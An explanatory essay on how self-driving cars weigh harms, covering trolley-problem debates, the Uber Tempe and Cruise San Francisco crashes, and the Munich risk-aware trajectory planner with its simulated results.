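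A Google patent that Goodall discusses separates people from property more clearly. It describes a car deciding whether to pull out from behind a truck to see a traffic light. The patent assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 10 to losing the camera's current view. The car would therefore accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian rather than lose the view for certain. Goodall notes that the numbers are only examples.

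Other researchers deliberately make severe harm dominate. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) puts injuries to pedestrians and damage that endangers occupants on one scale, where level *n* has a cost of (*n*!)². That gives 36 for level 3 and 576 for level 4, so one injury at level 4 counts as much as 16 at level 3. The US Department of Transportation's values rise much more slowly, with a severe injury counting about 2.5 times as much as a serious one. Even if the levels don't match exactly, the two scales could lead a car to make different choices.

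### Who gains and who is put in danger

The value of statistical life comes from decisions people make about their own safety. A worker offered a dangerous job can, in principle, turn it down, and gets higher wages for taking it. The pedestrian at the kerb gets nothing from the $20,000 the car saves by staying in lane, and nobody has asked for their consent. Goodall makes the related point that treating all lives as equal can still be unfair if the people who bear a risk don't share its benefits.

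Adding up everyone's profits hides this problem. In the example, the owners of the parked cars gain $20,000 and the pedestrian bears an expected loss of $14,200, so the total favours staying. The owners could afford to compensate the pedestrian for the danger, but they won't. If the pedestrian owned the damaged property, the calculation would be easier to defend, because the same person would gain and lose. The calculation is hardest to defend when the property belongs to the company that runs the car, because the company would be protecting its own money by endangering a stranger.

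Willingness to pay is also a doubtful measure of what people are owed. Someone with little money can't pay $14,200 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, but might refuse to accept that risk for the same sum. The department partly corrects for this by using one value for everybody, whatever their age or income.

These objections support a higher value for danger imposed on outsiders, but they don't remove the need for one. Any car that sometimes accepts a risk to people to avoid damage places an implied value on a life, equal to the damage divided by the smallest risk of death that it would accept the damage to avoid. If it accepts $20,000 of damage to avoid any risk above 1 in 10,000, the implied value is $200 million. Economists often object that such a high figure is wasteful, because the same money could save more lives elsewhere. That is a good argument about a government's safety budget,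 but it is weaker here because a car owner who avoids a repair bill is unlikely to spend the savings on road safety.

The US Department of Transportation says its values are meant to inform officials, who can also consider who would be harmed, and not to divide justifiable actions from unjustifiable ones. A planner that swerves at exactly 1 in 710 would be using the values as that kind of dividing line, which the department advises against.

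### Animals and traffic rules

Animals fit badly into a choice between people and property. A money-based objective might value a pet at what its owner would pay to save it and a stray at almost nothing, although both can suffer. A car that gave people strict priority would not brake for a dog if braking made a fatal rear-end collision even slightly more likely. Knox and colleagues suggest one penalty for harm to people and animals, but the designer must still decide how to weigh the two against each other.

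Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated car with a reward that initially ignored animals. The car lost 20 points for colliding with another car and earned 0.5 for driving straight. Injured cats lay in some lanes. Running one over carried no penalty, but changing lanes to avoid it meant losing the half point. Wu and Lin then adjusted the reward to discourage actions that people would almost never take, and the car hit far fewer cats, with no significant difference in collisions. However, the "human" driving behind this adjustment came from a program they had written to avoid cats first and collisions second, so the car was learning the researchers' ranking, which on a real road could lead a car to injure people to protect a cat.

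Minor traffic offences are easier to rank, because most people would cross a line to avoid a crash. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop before an obstacle but can miss it by crossing a double line into an empty lane. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above respecting the line, so the car crosses. The CIRL reward deducted 100 points for touching the opposite lane. If the deduction applied at every step, with ten steps a second, a car that spent half a second across the line would lose about 410 points, more than it would for hitting a pedestrian.

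Setting the penalty for an offence equal to its fine would have the opposite fault. With a $150 fine, the car would cross the line whenever doing so saved its passengers more than $150 worth of time, even if nobody was in danger. The fine is also a poor measure of how much harm a particular offence could do. Censi and colleagues suggest that a rulebook can instead penalise a speeding car for how long and how far it exceeds the limit, so that slowing down again limits the penalty.

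They also show how legal fault can enter the ranking. If an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, their car hits the obstacle in its own lane, because it would be to blame for a head-on crash. This seems reasonable when the obstacle is a fallen crate. But if a person has stumbled into the lane and the only alternative is to scrape an empty parked car, ranking fault first could make the car hit the person. A designer who includes fault therefore needs to rank it below serious harm to people.

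## Do self-driving cars meet such choices on real roads?

Many engineers and some philosophers think trolley cases have little to do with driving. They argue that a real car can't predict outcomes with certainty, that it rarely runs out of harmless options and can brake when it does, and that no part of its software is designed to choose a victim. These objections need separate answers. Some show only that a car is unlikely to meet a trolley case, which doesn't settle whether such cases can help in writing an objective function.

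### Planning without knowing the outcome

Goodall imagines a car deciding whether to change lanes. It estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. A tram driver choosing between two tracks in a trolley dilemma doesn't have to weigh such probabilities.

Roff makes this an argument about how driving software plans. A likely model for it is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the planner never sees the true state of the world, only sensor readings. It therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after every action and reading:

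$$b'(s')\propto P(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. The sum is the predicted probability of s′ after action a. The term in front of it is larger for states that would make the latest reading, o, more likely. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the planner scales the results to add up to 1.

Roff objects that a trolley case contains one decision with known results, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what information it will have and what it can do next. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a car estimates a 10% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. She then leans forward, as do 80% of people who step out and 10% of those who don't. The probability that she will step out rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The car can probably still stop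 if it slowed down while waiting for that evidence, but it may not be able to if it held its speed.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that uncertainty and value are separate parts of an expected-value calculation. Better sensors and predictions make the probabilities more accurate, but trolley cases are about the values assigned to the outcomes. The car in the example can't use the 47% to decide whether to stop until somebody has decided how bad it is to hit the pedestrian and how bad it is to stop for no reason.

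That answers the claim that uncertainty makes trolley cases irrelevant, but it assumes that a moral principle still works after the averaging. An absolute ban on redirecting harm doesn't, because it forbids nearly everything once risks are involved. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, warns about this step from certain to uncertain cases. One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the cases themselves. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, see no reason why a thought experiment couldn't have a switch that works 80% of the time.

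Roff also points out that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at trolley-like emergencies, and that someone would have to specify the right answer beforehand, because the system can't work it out mathematically. Roff takes this as a reason to set trolley cases aside. It could equally be a reason to use them to work out what matters before training starts, as Keeling wants to do.

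### Too rare to matter?

Few drivers ever have a fatal crash, and fewer still have time to compare victims first, but rarity alone is a weak reason to dismiss such choices. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* calculates that even one case in every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. Himmelreich, a critic of trolley cases, also rejects rarity as an objection, because rare situations are certain to occur eventually and the car will do something when they do.

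Himmelreich argues more convincingly that a trolley case requires both an unavoidable crash and enough control for the car to choose between crashes. If the emergency begins with a mechanical failure, the steering may have failed along with the brakes. If someone steps in front of a working car at low speed, the passenger would probably survive hitting a wall instead, so the two harms aren't equal. At speeds where either crash could be fatal, the car may have no time to do anything useful.

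Some rough physics suggests that this is a strong argument in towns and a weaker one on fast roads. Suppose the tyres can either slow the car or push it sideways at 7 metres per second squared, and the car must move 2 metres sideways to miss somebody. Leaving out reaction time, it needs these distances:

| Speed | To stop | To steer clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 6.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 10.5 m |
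| 100 km/h | 55.1 m | 21.0 m |

Below about 38 km/h, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer clear. At 100 km/h, a car could steer round a person 40 metres ahead, but would hit them at about 52 km/h if it only braked. That choice becomes a trolley case only if another person or a wall is in the path the car would steer into. Keeling gives the example of a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or steer into the side of the bridge.

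Keeling's main reply, which doesn't depend on how often any of this happens, compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature by assuming that its particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases well. Trolley cases similarly leave out detail to test whether one feature of an action, such as killing rather than letting die, makes a moral difference by itself.

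Keeling uses an imagined case against Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. He argues that if avoiding harm were all that mattered, a surgeon ought to kill one patient for organs that would save five. This is a little unfair, since a main goal needn't be the only one, but no amount of test driving would have revealed the problem.

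The comparison with gases is limited, though, because chemists can measure the pressures at which the gas law starts to fail, while nobody can measure where a moral principle does. People may also have poor instincts about cases so far from ordinary life. Himmelreich cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry that intuitions about trolleys respond to morally irrelevant details. The cases are probably more reliable for refuting a simple rule than for proving a complicated one.

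### Why not just brake?

Braking keeps the car in its lane, where other people expect it, and makes any crash less severe. Swerving sends it towards people it may not have detected, on surfaces where it may roll over or lose grip. These dangers are Hölzer's practical reason for braking by default, at least until cars can estimate them much better.

One international standard, UN Regulation 157, already comes close to that. It covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a human stands ready to take over. According to Hölzer, the car may swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users. The swerve also must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, or force a driver in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage. Lawlor (2021) reaches a similar rule from moral philosophy in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*,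 arguing that a car should not swerve if doing so puts others at risk, and that even people who would divert the trolley should accept this.

Braking by default can increase the risk of a death. Suppose braking alone leaves a pedestrian with a 10% chance of dying. The car could instead steer into a lane that it estimates is 95% likely to be empty, and a person in that lane would have a 50% chance of dying. Steering then carries a 2.5% risk of a death, a quarter of the risk from braking. But if the lane is really only 75% likely to be empty, steering carries a 12.5% risk and braking is better. The two risks are equal at 80%. A car whose estimates are often wrong by 15 or 20 percentage points should therefore brake, while one with more reliable estimates would cause avoidable deaths if it never steered.

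The regulation is also stricter than protecting life requires. Read literally, it forbids a car from scraping an empty vehicle to avoid hitting a child. German law seems to require the scrape, because it makes human life the highest priority when a car must choose between harms. Hölzer thinks the two sets of rules agree, because both allow swerving only when its results are foreseeable enough. That may hold when a car would leave the road at speed, but the results of a slow scrape along an empty car are highly foreseeable.

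Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though the article is based on doctoral research and the views in it are personal. Braking by default would suit manufacturers because it is easy to defend in court, and it is also a good response in most emergencies. Choosing it is still a moral decision, because any default can determine who dies.

### A good driver avoids the situation

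People often point out that a careful driver slows down before a blind corner and so never has to choose whom to hit beyond it. Basl and Behrends develop this point into an argument about machine learning. They imagine two programmers who disagree about training data. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes so that the car learns to do the right thing in them. The other wants to leave them out because practising them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even get it into more crashes.

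An example with invented numbers shows how the second programmer could be right. Suppose a fleet that never trains on such crashes has two of them and kills five people in each, plus 90 in other accidents, for a total of 100. A second fleet trains on them heavily and learns to kill one person instead of five. But it drives slightly worse the rest of the time, so it has three such crashes and kills 100 people in other accidents, for a total of 103. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the first fleet is better, although it does the wrong thing in every trolley case.

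Basl and Behrends conclude that designers should not copy the verdict on a trolley case directly into a car. The case can support a general principle, such as saving the most lives, which designers then have to apply to everything the car does. This seems right, with two reservations. First, they assume that the two kinds of training conflict, but the conflict may be small for a company that can generate more simulated driving of both kinds or handle emergencies in a separate checking layer. Second, their argument works best for principles that add up results. Someone who thinks it is wrong to redirect a death onto a bystander will still object even if the fleet does it only rarely.

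Avoiding emergencies also has a drawback, because it often means driving more slowly. Himmelreich therefore thinks the important questions arise in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. One human driver who goes a little too fast there barely affects the number of people hurt each year, but a fleet repeats the same approach at every crossing, so a small change in its software can injure or spare many people.

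### No part of the software picks victims

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suggest that a self-driving car follows an explicit rule. Many driving systems learn their behaviour from examples, and their engineers couldn't point to any rule about whom to hit.

Keeling agrees that this rules out one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take in a list of potential victims and return the permitted action, but no real car has enough information to run them. However, an account of what makes an action right doesn't also have to be a method for choosing one. A person who wants to make others as happy as possible may do better by being a loyal friend than by constantly calculating happiness. Similarly, designers could use a moral principle to judge a trained car's behaviour without building the principle into the car.

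Engineers can also measure the weights that a car's choices imply. Suppose they test a learned policy behind a simulated cyclist. It passes with a gap of 1 metre when waiting for a 1.5-metre gap would take 30 seconds, but waits when that would take only 10. Its choices imply that the extra half metre is worth between 10 and 30 seconds of delay. Tests like this can reveal a trade-off that nobody chose, although a learned policy may not apply it consistently across different streets or lighting conditions.

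Copying human drivers doesn't make the weights neutral. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that drivers' willingness to give way varies with a pedestrian's age, race and income, and a car that learns from their driving may do the same. The objection is correct about how the software works, but the company is still responsible for the result.

### Tempe, 2018: the price of a false alarm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the woman.

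| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her |
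| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert |

Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways into the car's path.

Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second delay that followed. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for a second. During that time, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

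A car that brakes hard for a false alarm, such as a plastic bag, may cause a crash behind it, but that danger would rarely justify much delay. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, and failing to stop for a real pedestrian has a 1 in 2 chance. Braking at once is then safer if more than about 1 alarm in 5,000 is real. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator could be relied on to act during it, and the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

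Under another rule, the car would brake up to its limits after the delay only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact. In effect, the design gave almost no weight to making an unavoidable crash less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut that to about 17 mph, or about 24 mph if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under that limit, removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

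The crash had other causes besides the objective. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's safety culture and noted that the company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake up to its limit even when a collision was unavoidable.

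### San Francisco, 2023: the rule to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two outside investigations, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

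The car made the second movement because of a safety rule. After some collisions, it was supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash, which here meant pulling over. This was reasonable after a minor bump, because a car standing in a live lane can cause more crashes and block ambulances. Cruise had already been in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. But the software had classified the impact as a side collision and had not registered that anyone was under the car.

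The software's mistake was to act on the label "side impact" as if it were certain. A stronger penalty for hurting pedestrians wouldn't have helped, because the software hadn't detected a person to apply it to. If clearing the lane is worth $1,000 and a life is valued at $14.2 million, the current official American figure, the car should stay still when the chance of killing somebody by moving is above 1 in 14,200. The software can't justify an estimate anywhere near that low when it has just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

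It could also have waited for remote staff, who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and had seen the woman on its bonnet, but by then it was already pulling over. Roff's model of planning describes the kind of planner the car lacked, one that keeps track of its own uncertainty and so can account for the value of waiting for more information. The car stopped only because it detected that its wheels were slipping, though it did not identify the cause. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

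The moments before the impact are more disputed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman draws a harsher conclusion from the same investigation. The woman was 21.5 feet ahead when she entered the robotaxi's lane, and the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that instant. It sent its braking command about half a second later. These accounts are compatible, since a car can be unable to predict an accident and still react to it too slowly.

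Koopman also found a trade-off that didn't involve the other driver. Several seconds earlier, the woman had walked across the robotaxi's own lane, and the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but the car was giving up some margin for error to make progress. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to take due care, and mentions reducing speed. This is the kind of mundane situation that interests Himmelreich.

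Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. They tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems probably disrupted it in several meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Journalists got a shorter clip that ended before the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the incident.

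### What the record can and can't show

In each crash, one woman was in danger and the car could have protected her by braking sooner or staying still, so neither was a forced choice between victims. There seems to be no documented case of a self-driving car that had to choose which of two people to hit. The investigations instead document trade-offs between false alarms and late braking, between clearing a lane and checking for an injured person, and between progress and caution at a crossing.

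A more recent crash fits the same pattern. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a large vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

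Braking was clearly the right response once the child appeared, so the harder question is whether the car should have been going 17 mph. On Waymo's figures, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going 15 mph. Driving at 15 instead of 17 mph adds about three and a half seconds over a 200-metre stretch outside a school. Although nobody could have known that the lower speed would matter that morning, a company can estimate how often it will matter across a fleet.

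In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar reduction in injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These results support the view that avoiding emergencies does far more good than choosing well in them. However, Waymo was involved in both studies, and neither measures how the cars distribute the remaining harm.

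These distances are also too short to show that trolley cases don't happen. If such cases occur once in 12 billion miles, as in Freewheeling's example, a company that has driven 200 million miles would have about a 1 in 60 chance of having met one. Even if a perfect search of those 200 million miles found none, it couldn't rule out a rate of one in 67 million miles at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 12 trillion miles a year that Freewheeling's figures imply would include about 180,000 cases.

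Crash reports may also miss forced choices that do occur. To recognise one, an investigator would need to know which other trajectories the car could have taken and whom each would have endangered, and injury counts do not include this information.

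## How should risk be shared between passengers and everyone else?

Passengers pay for a self-driving car, or at least for the ride, and the people around it don't, so a company that wants customers has a reason to protect its passengers first. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) examined this conflict in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

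Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding in a self-driving car with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy it. The median answer was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that put its passengers first. They didn't want the law to make the choice for them either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one.

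Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could cause more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill 20 if they favoured passengers and 19 if they minimised deaths. If 60% of drivers switch to the first kind, 52 people die. If the law allows only the second kind and 20% switch, about 84 die. This argument depends on buyers knowing how the car is set and caring enough to act on it. The survey answers are weak evidence for that, because they concerned a product nobody could buy in 2015. Robotaxi passengers also choose a ride without seeing the car's objective.

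The answers also depend on where people imagine themselves. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) asked some participants what they would want if they didn't know which affected person they would be. They were then more likely than other participants to favour cars that save more people. Moral Machine players, who judged as onlookers, slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

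In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to take the buyers' side when he told *Car and Driver* that a car that is certain to save one person should save the one inside it. He argued that a car can protect its occupants fairly reliably, but if it sacrifices them, there is no way to know what will happen next to the people it was meant to save. After wide press coverage, the parent company, Daimler, said that he had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

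Von Hugo gives a good reason to discount uncertain rescues, but not to give passengers priority. A 95% chance of saving one passenger saves 0.95 lives on average, while a 40% chance of saving three pedestrians saves 1.2. Daimler's principle doesn't settle the question either, because the car still has to act.

### Sharing risk in ordinary traffic

Forced choices between killing a passenger and killing a pedestrian are rare if they happen at all, but a car can easily shift small risks from one person to another. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the lorry lowers the risk to the passengers but raises the risk to the cyclist.

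A fleet of self-driving cars that always edged towards cyclists could still reduce total deaths. If deaths among vehicle occupants fell from 80 to 20 while deaths among cyclists rose from 20 to 30, the total would halve. Hölzer warns that a fall in overall crashes can conceal such a shift in risk.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, describe passengers and people outside the car as having competing claims to safety. They think a car can usually satisfy everyone's claim in normal driving, and needs a rule for choosing only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision. The example of the lorry and the cyclist suggests that claims also compete in normal driving, though only slightly. Evans and colleagues mention one possible rule for unavoidable collisions, which is always to favour the most vulnerable person, but taken literally it would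 let a passenger die to spare a cyclist a bruise.

A rule that compares risks can avoid this. Suppose a car can choose between two plans, with severity measured from 0 to 1. (The risks are far higher than in normal driving, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 | 0.03 | A |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.04 | 0.03 | B |
| Total risk | 0.05 | 0.06 | A |
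| Largest risk to anyone | 0.04 | 0.03 | B |
| Difference between the two | 0.03 | 0 | B |

A car that minimises total risk picks A, and so does a car that considers only its passenger's risk. A company whose car picks A could therefore be following either rule. A car that protects the person at most risk, or that equalises the risks, picks B.

A has the lower total risk, because B adds 0.02 to the passenger's risk and takes only 0.01 off the cyclist's. The argument for B is that in A the cyclist faces four times the passenger's risk, for the sake of somebody else's journey. A designer persuaded by this could still add the two risks together but give the cyclist's more weight. B is then the better option if the cyclist's risk counts more than twice as much as the passenger's.

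Unlike protecting the worst-off, equalising risk can favour a plan that is worse for everyone. A plan C that gave both people a risk of 0.05 would be worse than A for both of them, but a rule based only on the difference between their risks would rank C above A. Philosophers call this *levelling down*.

### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines these rules in a working planner built at the Technical University of Munich. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and groups them by how acceptable they are. It then follows the trajectory in the best available group that scores best on its objective function. It repeats this process ten times a second.

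To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, in the form of a bell curve around the most likely path. To estimate the harm, the planner calculates the change in speed that each party would suffer. For party A in a collision with B, this is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B},\qquad u^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

where m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between their directions of travel and u is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. If a 15-tonne lorry hits the car with the same 30 km/h difference, the car's speed changes by 27 km/h.

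A second formula converts this change into harm, from 0 to 1:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The three coefficients come from American crash reports, with separate sets for people inside and outside vehicles. One of them, c_area, depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury classed as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, so the scale doesn't distinguish a likely death from a likely serious injury. It also leaves out age, sex and property damage.

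The planner multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for each moment of the trajectory, and keeps the highest one for each person. It doesn't add the risks together, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist now and a tenth of a second later aren't independent.

Five principles then determine the choice:

- *Total risk*: the average of everyone's risks should be low.
- *Equal treatment*: the average difference between people's risks should be low.
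- *The worst-off*: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be low, however improbable it is.
- *Responsibility*: the risk to people who helped to cause the danger counts for less.
- *Maximum acceptable risk*: the planner rejects any trajectory above a set limit if it has an alternative.

When the planner sorts trajectories, staying under the limit takes strict priority. It ranks the trajectories under the limit by risk, comfort and progress. If every trajectory exceeds the limit or leads to a collision, it minimises risk alone. In one of Geisslinger's tests, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook because the time saved outweighed the danger. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter.

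The other four principles form a weighted sum. The responsibility discount applies only to the average risk. If a cyclist's share of responsibility is 0.5, only half of the cyclist's risk counts towards that average, but all of it counts towards equal treatment. The share must stay below 1, so the car never ignores anyone completely.

Geisslinger and colleagues propose three grounds for responsibility. One is breaking traffic rules, which the planner would detect by calculating the area each person could legally reach. Another is having had more options to avoid the crash, as the driver behind usually has in a rear-end collision. The third is driving a motor vehicle at all, since its mass and speed create most of the danger on the road. This counts against the car's own passengers. In the two-plan example, the planner would have to discount the passenger's risk by half before the total stopped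 favouring A. Geisslinger and colleagues recommend only a small discount, and admit that a planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

The Munich planner protects the worst-off in an unusual sense, by reducing the largest *harm* rather than the largest *risk*, as in the table above. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 0.04 in plan A is a 5% chance of a crash with a harm of 0.8, while the 0.03 in plan B is a 3.3% chance of a faster crash with a harm of 0.9. The cyclist is safer in B, but the Munich rule prefers A because its crash is less harmful.

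This term can also outweigh the others even when all the weights are equal. The plans differ by 0.1 in their greatest harm but by only 0.005 in average risk, so the worst-off principle has 20 times the effect of total risk on the comparison. The planner reduces this effect by raising the greatest harm to a power of at least 1, but a higher power shrinks mild harms much more than severe ones.

### Who got hurt in 2,000 scenarios

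Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a self-regarding planner, which counted only the risk to its own occupants, and a standard one that ignored risk. In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from an online survey: 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off and 12% for equal treatment. He also tried each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, on a scale where 1 is roughly one serious injury.

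| What the planner counted | Its occupants | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users (part of "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Its occupants' risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| The worst-off | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

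Even the planner that considered only its own occupants nearly halved total harm, because avoiding a crash protects both sides. Combining the principles then cut harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. In exchange, harm to the self-driving car's occupants rose by 0.51. Subtracting the columns shows that harm to people in other vehicles rose by about 1.07, roughly twice as much.

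The case for combining principles is weaker than the case for counting outsiders at all. Minimising total risk alone did slightly better than the combination for everyone except vulnerable road users, for whom the combination led by only 0.08, a difference that could easily be chance with so few crashes. Equal treatment alone protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with minimising the total, it reduced their harm by 0.69 and increased the occupants' harm by 5.42, which looks a lot like levelling down. The worst-off principle alone was almost as bad as ignoring risk, which is unsurprising because it disregards probability.

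The limit on acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between a selfish and a fair planner. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners. The limit hardly changed how the harm was divided. A stricter limit of one in a million led to slightly more harm, 12.73, possibly because the simulated traffic never reacts, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit.

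The experiment's main weakness is that the other road users followed fixed paths and would drive into the back of a car in their way, which made some crashes unavoidable. This also put the whole burden of avoiding crashes on the self-driving car, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. The planner's risk estimates covered uncertainty about where people would go, but not the possibility that the car had failed to detect them.

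### When the principles disagree

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the paper objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

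The worst-off principle seems open to the first complaint. The Munich group traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed arranging a society's basic institutions to benefit its least advantaged members. Those people live under the institutions all their lives, but the person who would suffer most in a particular crash isn't necessarily disadvantaged in any other way, and will almost certainly never be in that crash.

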